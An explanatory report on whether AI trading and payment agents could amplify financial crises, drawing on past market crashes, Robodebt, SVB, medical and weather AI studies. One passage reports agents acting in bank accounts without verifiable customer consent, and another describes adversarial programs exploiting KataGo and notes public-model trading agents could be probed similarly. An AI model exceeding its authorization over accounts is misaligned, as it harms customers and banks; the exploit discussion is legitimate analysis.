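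Kohli's result comes from one simulation by an independent researcher, and it depends on how the simulation represents opinions. If every model concluded that the whole market was about to fall, they would presumably cause selling everywhere. But the result is a good reason not to treat the correlation between models as a direct measure of crash risk. Agents running on forty different models could still sell together if they all followed the same stop-loss rule.

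### The trading records that could settle the question

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is running *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will use a simulated market to compare LLM-based portfolio managers with ones that follow fixed rules. Its page, last updated in June 2026, lists it as ongoing and gives no results.

Another simulation would help, but researchers need real trading data more. Some of it may already exist. Wang and Saxena note that the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. To find out whether those agents make the same mistakes, researchers would need to know which model and version placed each order, what instructions it had, what it had just read, and whether the model chose the order or an automatic rule triggered it. Anand and colleagues want regulators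 to require firms to disclose the types of AI they use and how they trained them, which would supply some of this information.

Researchers could compare accounts that share a model with accounts that use different ones, on the same day and after the same news. They would also need a comparison group of human investors, since people also buy popular shares at the same time. The best evidence might come from days when an AI company replaces one model with another. If accounts using the new model suddenly began to trade more alike while other accounts did not change, the model would be the likely cause.

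However, agents that make similar trades may all be right. If they all buy a share that later does well, the decision may have been sound, though a single later price is weak evidence of that. False news stories that publishers quickly correct would give a cleaner test, because researchers would know which trades were based on an error. They could measure how many agents sold, how quickly they sold, and whether agents that checked a second source kept their shares.

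The records would also have to include a severe market fall. Agents that differ on ordinary days might all follow the same selling rule in a crash, or they might split as the copies of R1 did. A few quiet months of data could not show which would happen, even with millions of trades.

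## What has happened when algorithms ran markets and public payments

LLM agents have not yet been widely used during a severe market-wide crash, but simpler software was in use during several. Those crashes are the best available evidence of whether automation turns small shocks into large ones.

Software can also do harm by repeating a single mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it, even if it doesn't amplify a shock. The first seven episodes in the table involved algorithms, though their role in Tokyo is disputed. People made the main decisions in the last two.

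| Episode | Trigger | How it grew | Loss | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance, October 1987 | Higher interest rates and a proposed tax | Formulas sold shares as prices fell | Dow fell 22.6% in a day | About two years to regain its peak | Federal Reserve support and company share purchases |
| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | Probably one large fund's sales | Funds with similar holdings lost money and sold too | About 25% for a simulated fund | Three days, then a sharp rebound | Selling stopped and new money arrived |
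| Flash crash, May 2010 | A $4.1 billion selling program | The program sold faster as trading volume rose | Dow fell about 9%, but closed 3% down | 36 minutes | Buyers returned after a five-second pause |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | A faulty software update | The software kept repeating orders | Over $460 million | 45 minutes | Staff stopped the system |
| Tokyo, August 2024 | A Japanese rate rise and weak US jobs data | Investors with borrowed money had to sell | Nikkei fell 12.4% in a day | About a week | Buyers returned |
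| Zillow, 2021 | House prices rose more slowly than forecast | The company overpaid for thousands of houses | $881 million over the year | Several months | Zillow closed the business |
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | A new way of calculating debts | The government applied one faulty rule to everyone | A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts | Over four years | A court challenge |
| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | A $1.8 billion loss on bonds | Depositors ran because others were running | The bank failed | Two days | A government guarantee of deposits |
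| AI-related shares, July 2026 | Doubts about spending on AI | Investors with borrowed money had to sell | Chip share index fell 21% | About a month | Forced selling eased and buyers returned |

### The formula behind the 1987 crash

Portfolio insurance was a formula for limiting a fund's losses. The fund sold shares as prices fell, so that it would be mostly in cash before its losses became too large.

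Suppose a fund worth $100 million is managed so that its value never falls below $80 million. In a simple version of the strategy, the fund holds four times the gap between its value and that minimum in shares, and the rest in cash. The gap is $20 million, so it starts with $80 million in shares. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund loses $8 million and the gap shrinks to $12 million. The formula now allows only $48 million in shares, but the fund still has $72 million, so it must sell a third of them.

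This works well for one fund. But by October 1987, funds were using the strategy to protect an estimated $60–90 billion of shares, and they would all need buyers at the same time.

Share prices fell by about 10% in the three trading days before Monday, October 19. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady reported the following January that the funds should have sold at least $12 billion by that Friday under their formulas, but had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders guessed that more sales were coming and tried to sell first. On Monday the insured funds sold about $6 billion of shares and index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index), and the Dow fell 22.6%.

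But the formulas cannot fully explain the crash. The insured funds accounted for only about 15% of that day's trading, and the economist Richard Roll found that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20% that month, including many where portfolio insurance was rare.

In 1990, Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland, a co-inventor of portfolio insurance, suggested why a modest amount of formula-driven selling could do great damage. Other investors cannot see why a fund is selling. If they assume it has bad news about the economy, they will sell too, even though the formula contains no information about the economy.

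### Funds that had never heard of one another

In August 2007, several funds that chose shares by computer lost huge sums within days, while the overall US market ended the week slightly higher. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same kind because they did not have the funds' trading records. The strategy bought shares that had done badly the day before and bet against those that had done well.

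They assumed the fund had $8 of positions for every $1 of its own money. It lost 4.6% on Tuesday, 11.3% on Wednesday and 11.4% on Thursday, or about 25% altogether. On Friday it gained 23.7%, which left it about 7% below where it started.

Khandani and Lo think a large fund probably sold its shares quickly on the Tuesday, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions, whether or not the funds knew of each other. Some of those funds then had to sell to reduce their debts, which hurt the others again.

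The rebound is good evidence that the selling had pushed prices too far. But a fund that sold on Thursday to satisfy its lenders missed Friday's gains and was left with a permanent loss. Goldman Sachs and other investors put $3 billion into one of the bank's funds the following week.

### The flash crash, minute by minute

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 is the best-documented case because regulators could see who made each trade. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records. All times below are New York time.

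1. **Before 2:32 p.m.** Investors were already nervous about the European debt crisis, as CNNMoney (2010) reported, and there were fewer buyers than usual.
2. **2:32.** A mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. **2:32–2:41.** High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. Other traders bought the futures and sold shares, which passed the pressure on to the stock market.
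4. **2:41–2:44.** High-frequency traders had built up about 3,300 contracts and now sold about 2,000 of them, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They also traded rapidly with one another, which increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
5. **2:45:28.** Offers to buy had dwindled to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software automatically stopped trading for five seconds.
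6. **2:45:33.** Trading resumed, buyers came back and futures prices began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause.
7. **2:40–3:00.** Many individual shares were still in trouble. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40.
8. **3:08.** Futures were back near their earlier price.

The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points before ending the day 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

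A target based on volume was dangerous because resales of the program's own contracts counted towards the volume and so raised the target. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute. If nobody resells what the program sells, its sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. If fast traders resell each of those contracts five times, the program's sales settle at almost 2,000. With eight resales its sales reach about 4,700, and with eleven or more they keep growing until the program runs out of contracts or somebody stops it.

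The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, less than 1% of the day's total, so its sales were small compared with the disruption that followed. The data company Nanex disputed that the program was to blame, arguing that it only waited for buyers and never sold at whatever price was available. Another study, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of the program's orders did sell at whatever price was available.

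High-frequency traders do not seem to have panicked. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' buying and selling was related to price changes in the same way during the fall as on the three previous days. But all the short-term traders who normally stand between buyers and sellers, including the high-frequency traders, held at most about 6,000 contracts between them, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Software that behaves normally in a crisis may therefore be little help if it normally holds positions for only a few seconds.

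### A disputed role in Tokyo

On August 5, 2024, Japan's Nikkei share index fell 12.4%, its biggest one-day drop since 1987. It rose 10.2% the next day, and about a week later it was back above its level on the Friday before the drop.

Many investors had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy assets elsewhere. Suppose an investor had $100,000 of her own and borrowed ¥153 million to buy another $1 million of US shares. When Japan's central bank raised rates and US jobs data disappointed, the yen rose from about 153 per dollar to about 142. She then needed $1.077 million to repay the loan, so she had lost more than three-quarters of her own money before counting any fall in her shares. Her lender might well have told her to sell.

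Economists at the Bank for International Settlements emphasized this kind of forced selling, while some commentators blamed trading algorithms, including ones that sell when prices become more volatile. Both explanations could be right, because volatility-triggered selling would have added to the forced sales. But nobody appears to have published an account-by-account reconstruction like the one for the flash crash, so the Tokyo episode is weak evidence about algorithms either way.

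The VIX, an automatically calculated index of expected volatility in US shares, jumped above 65 before the New York market opened. The Bank for International Settlements later traced much of the jump to a wide gap between buying and selling quotes rather than to actual trades. A fund that sold automatically when the VIX passed a set level could have been reacting largely to a lack of quotes.

### One mistake, repeated

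Knight Capital, a US trading firm, installed new software on seven of its eight servers in the summer of 2012 but missed the eighth. That server still had a program that the firm had stopped using in 2003. On August 1, orders meant for the new software activated the old program.

The old program was supposed to break a customer's order into small pieces and stop once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so the program no longer stopped. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that the program sent more than four million orders while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million in 45 minutes.

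Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven good servers, which activated the old program on those too. The system had also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight needed a $400 million rescue, but the market as a whole was barely affected.

**Zillow**, a property website, used software to estimate what houses would sell for a few months later, and relied on those estimates to buy houses for resale. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, just as price rises slowed. It wrote off $304 million that quarter and closed its house-buying business in November.

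House prices were still rising, so the shock was small. But press reports suggested that Zillow's managers had raised its offers to buy more houses, so the software was not solely to blame. The damage was mostly limited to Zillow, and its rivals Opendoor and Offerpad kept buying.

**Robodebt**, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, did far more harm to ordinary people. It used no machine learning. The government had annual income figures from the tax office, but benefits depended on fortnightly income. The software divided each person's annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

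Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would average her annual income of A$13,000 over the whole year, counting A$500 for each fortnight she was on benefits. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, it would calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each of those 13 fortnights. She would receive a demand for A$2,600 although she had reported everything correctly.

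Officials had used income averaging before, but they had also investigated cases individually. Automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week and left recipients to prove that they did not owe the money. The government unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

The scheme ran from 2015 until a court challenge in 2019, even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful and a tribunal member had ruled against it in 2017. The government later repaid the money. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and heard evidence linking it to suicides.

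Robodebt caused so much harm because the government applied one bad rule to a very large number of people and ignored the complaints. One error did not cause the next, the way falling prices cause further falls. Knight's owners saw their losses within an hour and had every reason to stop them. The government had much less reason to look for Robodebt's errors because they brought in money.

### Crises that people managed by themselves

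A fair assessment also compares algorithms with what happens without them. On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise money. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. Together, those sums were more than 80% of its deposits at the end of 2022.

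Washington Mutual, the largest US bank to fail in 2008, lost $16.7 billion in deposits over about ten days. Phone banking and social media made the later run on Silicon Valley Bank faster, as BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten* notes, but people still decided to withdraw the money. Their reaction was sensible, because over 90% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. The panic spread to other banks until the government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which had also failed, and the Federal Reserve offered banks new loans.

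AI companies' shares had a similar problem in July 2026. At the start of the month, hedge funds' positions in these companies were near record highs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Hedge funds sold chip stocks for a fourth week*). Investors then began to doubt that technology companies would keep spending so much on AI. A powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot added to the doubts (CNA, *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades*).

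The main index of chip shares fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008. Mint's *Wall Street's Favorite Bet Comes Undone as Chips Whipsaw Market* reported that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund led by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had to sell billions of dollars of shares to meet margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more cash when an investment loses value. Bloomberg's *Tech Trade May See Bigger Retail Influence After July Rout, JPMorgan Says* (2026) reported that JPMorgan analysts inferred that other technology funds had been forced to sell too. The analysts based this on the size of the funds' losses, not on records of their trades.

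This was mainly a case of people betting on AI with borrowed money, not of AI doing the trading, but it did involve an automatic selling rule. Some investors owned funds designed to return three times the daily return of an index. Such a fund with $100 million of investors' money needs $300 million of exposure to chip shares. If the index falls by 10%, the fund loses $30 million and its exposure drops to $270 million. It now needs only $210 million, three times its remaining $70 million, so it must sell $60 million that day. One popular fund of this type lost more than half its value.

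The S&P 500 lost only 0.1% in July because many investors moved their money from chip companies into software, banks and property, according to insider.gr's *Το μεγάλο sell off στις μετοχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Kohli's simulation had predicted much the same pattern for investors who merely prefer one kind of share to another.

People can start a run or a fire sale without algorithms, but it is unclear whether software would make the next one worse.

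### Barr's warning about deposits

Barr (2026), in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, argued in Milan on November 16 that AI agents could speed up bank runs. Bank customers have so far had to order each transfer themselves. An AI agent could detect that another bank pays more interest, or that the customer's current bank looks unstable, and move the money at once. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), if many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold in minutes, before the bank could find cash or regulators could step in.

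Barr also said that large banks already find agents trying to act in customers' accounts without consent the bank can verify. He gave no figures and named no banks. He knew of no large-scale use of generative AI to trade autonomously, so his warning about runs is a forecast.

Others think such a run is unlikely any time soon. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical obstacles and depositors' inertia. Most people leave their savings where they are even when another bank pays more. This inertia protects banks, but a good agent would remove it, because finding a better rate and switching banks is a chore people would want an agent to do. Crosman's argument is therefore better evidence about the next year or two than about a time when most savers have agents.

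Signs of trouble at a bank would probably be the more dangerous of the two triggers in Barr's speech, because agents looking for them could start a self-fulfilling run. Agents looking for higher interest would move money even from a healthy bank, but the bank could often keep its customers by paying more. Deposit insurance would help prevent a run if the agents took it into account, but many businesses keep far more in the bank than insurance covers.

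A run on one bank cannot exceed its deposits, and the run on Silicon Valley Bank nearly reached that limit without AI agents. Agents could still make a run faster and start runs on several banks at once. Speed matters because a bank needs time to borrow. Silicon Valley Bank's run took two days, and the bank still could not transfer enough collateral in time when it tried to borrow more from the Federal Reserve.

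The worry is fairly new among market participants. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of contacts in a Federal Reserve survey, published three days before the speech, named AI as a risk to the financial system. They were mostly worried about cyberattacks, AI companies' debts and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint.

### How strongly the market falls fed on themselves

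A quick rebound allows a rough estimate of amplification. If prices fall by 9% and soon recover to 3% below where they began, the news may have justified only the 3% fall. On that assumption, the multiplier is 9/3 = 3. Setting 1/(1 − k) equal to 3 gives k = 2/3, which means each fall causes a further fall two-thirds as large.

| Episode | Largest fall | Loss after the rebound | Multiplier | Implied k |
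|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 (Dow, two days later) | 22.6% | 9.7% | 2.3 | 0.57 |
| May 2010 (Dow, same day) | 9.2% | 3.2% | 2.9 | 0.65 |
| August 2024 (Nikkei, next day) | 12.4% | 3.4% | 3.6 | 0.72 |

These values are at least about twice as high as Meng and Chen's range of 0.15–0.35, which fits Danielsson's argument that firms behave differently in an emergency. But they are crude, because they include panic by people as well as selling by software, and the market might have misjudged the news at both points. Choosing three of the most famous crashes also guarantees large values.

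A more serious problem with these figures is that the formula works only if k is below 1. The Federal Reserve intervened in 1987 and a trading pause interrupted the market in 2010, and the true k might have been above 1 for a few minutes or hours before each of these interventions. The figures therefore don't show whether a market in those two of the three cases was fairly stable or was rescued in time.

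### Missing cases

The record also leaves out the days when algorithms prevented trouble, because nobody writes a report when a program buys shares that a nervous person would have sold and prices stay steady. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, found that automated trading made it cheaper to buy and sell large companies' shares on the New York Stock Exchange. That is a benefit on thousands of ordinary days, but the finding gives little information about a crash.

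None of these episodes was a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence that algorithm-driven catastrophes are very unlikely. If the chance of one had been 7.4% in every year since 1987, there would still have been a 5% chance of getting through all 39 years without one. The record is long enough to rule out a catastrophe every few years, but too short to distinguish an annual risk of one in fifty from one in ten thousand.

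Even that calculation assumes that the future will resemble the past. The programs of 1987 and 2010 followed fixed formulas, whereas LLM agents might refuse to sell at an absurd price. They might also all be misled by the same false headline, as they were in Wang and Saxena's experiment. Unlike the CrowdStrike software outage of July 2024, none of the market episodes began with a fault at a supplier that most firms shared. None disabled the payment system during a bank run, either.

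## Whether success in diagnosis and closed systems carries over to the economy

People who want algorithms to run more of the economy often cite successes outside finance. Software helps radiologists find tumors, cools buildings with less electricity and beats doctors at hard diagnoses in written tests. These results are impressive, but most come from tasks where nobody reacts to the answer and researchers can check thousands of cases. In a financial crisis, people react to what an algorithm predicts or does, and researchers don't have thousands of past crises to check it against.

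### What AI has done well in medicine and industry

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The trial randomly divided almost 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other, software rated the risk of each mammogram, and two radiologists read the riskiest ones while one read the rest. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

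The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That 12% difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the trial was designed to test whether AI was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

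Working out a diagnosis from scratch is less structured, because someone has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, which does this by having several AI agents propose and challenge diagnoses. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes the test, in which a doctor or an AI system starts with a short case summary and requests more information step by step before committing to an answer.

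The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time and generalist doctors 36.1%. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. These doctors could use reference materials. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that doctors without them scored only 22% on the hard cases. Most of the ability seems to come from the underlying general-purpose model. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the hard cases, and that MAI-DxO added about four points while cutting the cost of each case by roughly $3,000.

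Every case in this test was a simulation, and nobody measured whether patients would have done better. The doctors worked alone, without the specialists who would normally see such patients. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the emergency cases all had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and that another program could invent a result if a patient's file did not answer a question. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the official diagnosis in 13, so the answers for the other cases may contain mistakes too.

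Other evidence suggests that the ability extends beyond the simulation. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an earlier study that used the records of real emergency patients in Boston. An OpenAI model matched the doctors and often outperformed them, from the patient's arrival to admission.

Data center cooling is a good industrial example because an electricity meter can measure the benefit. Google reported in 2016 that software from its AI lab DeepMind had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At first the software only made recommendations, but by 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly, with average savings of about 30%. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones within the safety limits. A conventional control system checked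 each instruction, and the operators could take over at any time. DeepMind's researchers and their partners reported savings of 9% and 13% in a later test at two other sites.

All of these tasks pass most of the five-part test for closed problems. A tumor does not change in response to the software looking for it, and a cooling fan follows the same physics every day. But temperature control, like bank supervision, can become a more open task once everyone automates it. A smart thermostat may save one household money, but a million thermostats with the same default schedule could overload the power grid by all turning the heating on at 6 a.m.

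### Failures inside bounded tasks

Epic, which sells patient-record software to many US hospitals, also supplied them with a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Judging by Epic's figures, the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76–83% of the time. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,500 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found that it did so 63% of the time, while guessing would achieve 50%. At the alarm level they tested, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised the alarm in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those alarms was correct.

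Epic overhauled the model in 2022, advising hospitals to retrain it on their own patients and making it rely less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the old model was partly repeating their judgment. In another Michigan study in 2024, the original model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers counted its scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

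A bank could make the same mistake with a model that predicts loan defaults partly from signs that a loan officer is worried, such as a call to the borrower's employer. The model would look accurate while the loan officers were still there. If the bank replaced them with the model, the calls would stop and the predictions would get worse.

The board game Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner, shows a different weakness. The program KataGo plays Go better than any human, yet Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program that beat it in more than 97% of games. Human amateurs can beat the attacker. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not recognize the danger until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's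 help.

KataGo learned by playing itself millions of times, but good players rarely build such rings, so it had little practice with them. The trick also worked against other strong Go programs. KataGo's developers then trained it on these positions, but in 2024 researchers found a new attack that beat the improved version 91% of the time. The researchers also tried two other defenses, and newly trained attackers beat both.

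This result is worrying for trading agents because traders can profit from finding such weaknesses. A trader who discovered one in a popular agent could use it against every firm that ran the agent. However, the attackers needed a copy of KataGo to practice against, and a bank would keep its trading system secret. An agent built on a publicly available LLM would be easier to study.

### Forecasting weather that breaks records

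Weather is a useful test of how AI handles unfamiliar cases because some place sets a new weather record almost every day. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for places where the temperature or wind passed its 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020, although many came from neighboring places in the same heat wave.

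One study compared three AI models with a leading forecast that calculates the weather from physical equations. The AI models were generally more accurate over the whole year, but the physics-based forecast was better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models underestimated temperatures during record heat, and their errors grew roughly in proportion to how far the old record was exceeded. They also tended to be wrong about the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data.

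Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested are designed to predict the average of all possible outcomes. Suppose a city's record is 40°C, and there is an 80% chance that tomorrow will reach 36°C and a 20% chance that it will reach 41°C. The average is 37°C, so a model that predicts averages will forecast a temperature below the record even if it has the probabilities right. A single physics-based simulation produces one possible outcome, which will sometimes be 41°C.

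Newer AI models produce dozens of possible outcomes, so Wessel and colleagues compared two such models with a physics-based system that does the same. The AI models were clearly better at predicting heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than anything in the physics-based system's 50 simulations, compared with 9–17% for one AI model and 11–21% for the other. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based system's misses to a similar level, but the AI models still gave better probabilities overall.

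The AI models' advantage was smaller at individual weather stations, where they missed about half of the records and the physics-based system missed 62–63%. The ranking also became less clear when Wessel and colleagues used a different dataset to identify where records had been broken. They studied only heat in a single year and do not rule out that AI has trouble with events beyond its training data.

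AI forecasts of tropical cyclones have had mixed results. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI model predicted storm locations better than a physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. The AI models also placed the strongest winds more accurately but underestimated their strength. An emergency planner relying on these forecasts would know better which town to evacuate but might expect too little damage.

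A more direct test is to remove the extreme cases from a model's training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a study that removed the strongest cyclones, and the resulting model could not forecast storms of Category 5, the highest level. But Zhang and colleagues cite an AI model that predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A financial model might likewise recognize a kind of bank run that was new to one country if it had learned from similar runs in others.

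The weather results therefore count against the claim that AI always fails when something has never happened before. They also suggest that banks should ask a model for the whole range of possible losses, because a single best estimate will hide a small chance of disaster, just as the estimate of 37°C hid the record.

Weather forecasters have two advantages that banks lack. The atmosphere follows the same physics during a heat wave as on any other day, whereas bankers may change their behavior entirely in a panic. Forecasters can also check a model against thousands of records in a year. Systemic financial crises are so rare that a bank could use a model for decades before finding out how it performs in one.

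### An AI agent in charge of a bank's payments

Some financial tasks look almost as bounded as cooling a building. For example, large banks pay one another through systems that settle each payment separately and immediately. A bank needs cash in the system to send a payment, and holding that cash costs money. It can hold less if it waits for other banks' payments to arrive, but then its own payments are late.

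In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's o3 model could manage this balance. They gave it three short written scenarios and repeated each one ten times.

| Scenario | What the agent did | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| It has $10 and two $1 payments waiting, and may soon need to make an urgent $10 payment | Delayed both small payments | 10 of 10 |
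| It has $10 and payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment | Sent only the $1 payment | 9 of 10 |
| It must choose how much cash to set aside for three periods, given the costs of cash and delay | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

The agent's consistency is fairly impressive, since it had no special training in payments. It gave the same answers when the amounts were in billions. In a separate exercise, an agent filled in an online form with similar questions by itself and tended to ask for human help when a payment looked suspicious, for example when a client who normally sent $1–5 million ordered several transfers of $50 million.

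The agent's judgment was less impressive than its consistency. In the second scenario, sending $1 was an odd compromise. If the expected $2 did not arrive, the bank would have only $9, too little for the urgent payment. If the $2 did arrive, the bank could have sent $2 and still had the full $10, so the agent risked running short without getting the full benefit.

The first scenario raises a question about caution. Let *p* be the chance of the urgent payment. Delaying $2 for certain in order to protect a possible $10 payment makes sense only if

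cost of delaying an urgent dollar ÷ cost of delaying an ordinary dollar > 2 / (10 × *p*)

When *p* is 50%, the right-hand side is 0.4, so waiting is clearly sensible. When *p* is 0.1%, it is 200, but the agent still delayed both payments in seven of ten runs. The prompt gave no costs, so the delays might have been reasonable, but the agent couldn't tell whether they were.

The agent also underestimated the chance of having to borrow in the third scenario, putting it at 0.045%, because it considered only the case in which both expected payments failed to arrive. The bank would run short if either one failed and the urgent payment came due. The chance of that is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%, forty times the agent's estimate. Setting aside $5 was still a good choice at the stated costs. But the 1.8% figure assumes the two failures are unrelated, and in a crisis many banks may stop paying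 at once.

A current model would probably get the arithmetic right, but that would not fix the experiment's main limitation, which is that the agent considered only its own bank. Suppose three banks each have $10, and each owes $2 to the next one in a circle. If they all pay at about the same time, each bank sends $2, receives $2 and still has $10 for an emergency. If they all wait, as the agent recommended in the first scenario, each bank still has $10, but all the payments are late. Waiting can protect a single bank, but when banks do it on a large scale, it can bring a payment system to a halt.

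Aldasoro and Desai warn of this kind of gridlock, and of similar AI systems all acting alike, but they did not test for either. In their working paper, they suggest that banks could automate routine cash management. In the journal version, they ask only whether AI can *assist* with it, which better describes what they tested.

### Why one misdiagnosis does not cause the next

When a radiologist misses a tumor, the patient may die, but the next patient's scan is no harder to read. The total harm from such mistakes is the sum of the harm to each patient. For these mistakes, *k* is zero and the multiplier is 1 in the formula used earlier for market crashes, where each fall causes a further fall *k* times as large.

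A forced sale is different because it changes the price for everyone. Suppose a fund's trading agent mistakenly sells a large holding and pushes the share price down by 2%. If fifty other funds each own $1 billion of those shares, they lose $20 million each, or $1 billion in total, although none of them made a mistake. Some of them may then have to sell too, as happened in August 2007.

The same error rate can therefore be acceptable in a hospital and dangerous in a market. If software makes one serious mistake in 10,000 decisions and a person makes two, a hospital that switches to software will halve the harm. A market that switches might have fewer mistakes but larger crashes, if the remaining mistakes tend to happen at the same time and set off further sales.

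Some medical errors also spread beyond one patient. A doctor who sends a child with measles back to school may cause a dozen more cases. False alarms can harm other patients by taking up nurses' time. But hospitals usually have more time to contain these problems than traders have in a crash.

### If every hospital used the same model

Diagnosis differs less from finance if many hospitals rely on one diagnostic model. Suppose a country has 100 screening regions, and each region's software has a 1% chance per year of developing a fault that makes it miss 500 cancers. If each region uses different software and the faults are unrelated, about one region a year will have a fault on average. The chance that ten or more will have one in the same year is less than one in a million.

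If all 100 regions use the same software, there is a 1% chance each year that they all develop the fault together and miss 50,000 cancers, without one region's error causing another's. The average is still 500 missed cancers per year, but the worst case is far worse.

Hospitals have already had a milder version of this problem. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's sepsis model issued 43% more alarms at 24 US hospitals in the three weeks after the first COVID-19 cases in 2020, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alarm more than doubled. The University of Michigan switched the alarms off that April. One unfamiliar disease disrupted the same model at many hospitals at once, when staff were already under great pressure.

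That fault was easy to notice because it produced alarms, but missed cancers are much harder to notice. At the rate in MASAI's standard group, a program that screened 20,000 women a year would have about 35 interval cancers on average. A software fault that raised that number by 12% would add about four, while chance alone typically moves the total up or down by about six. Even MASAI, with more than 100,000 women, could not establish whether a difference of that size was real. A national cancer registry could detect the fault by combining results from many hospitals, but only after the cancers had begun to appear.

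Updating the software would not necessarily remove a shared blind spot. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an old and a new version of one commercial model on Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figure stayed at about 45%. That limit is partly unavoidable, since some of those tumors may have been invisible at the time. Still, flagging nearly half of these missed cancers is a point in the software's favor.

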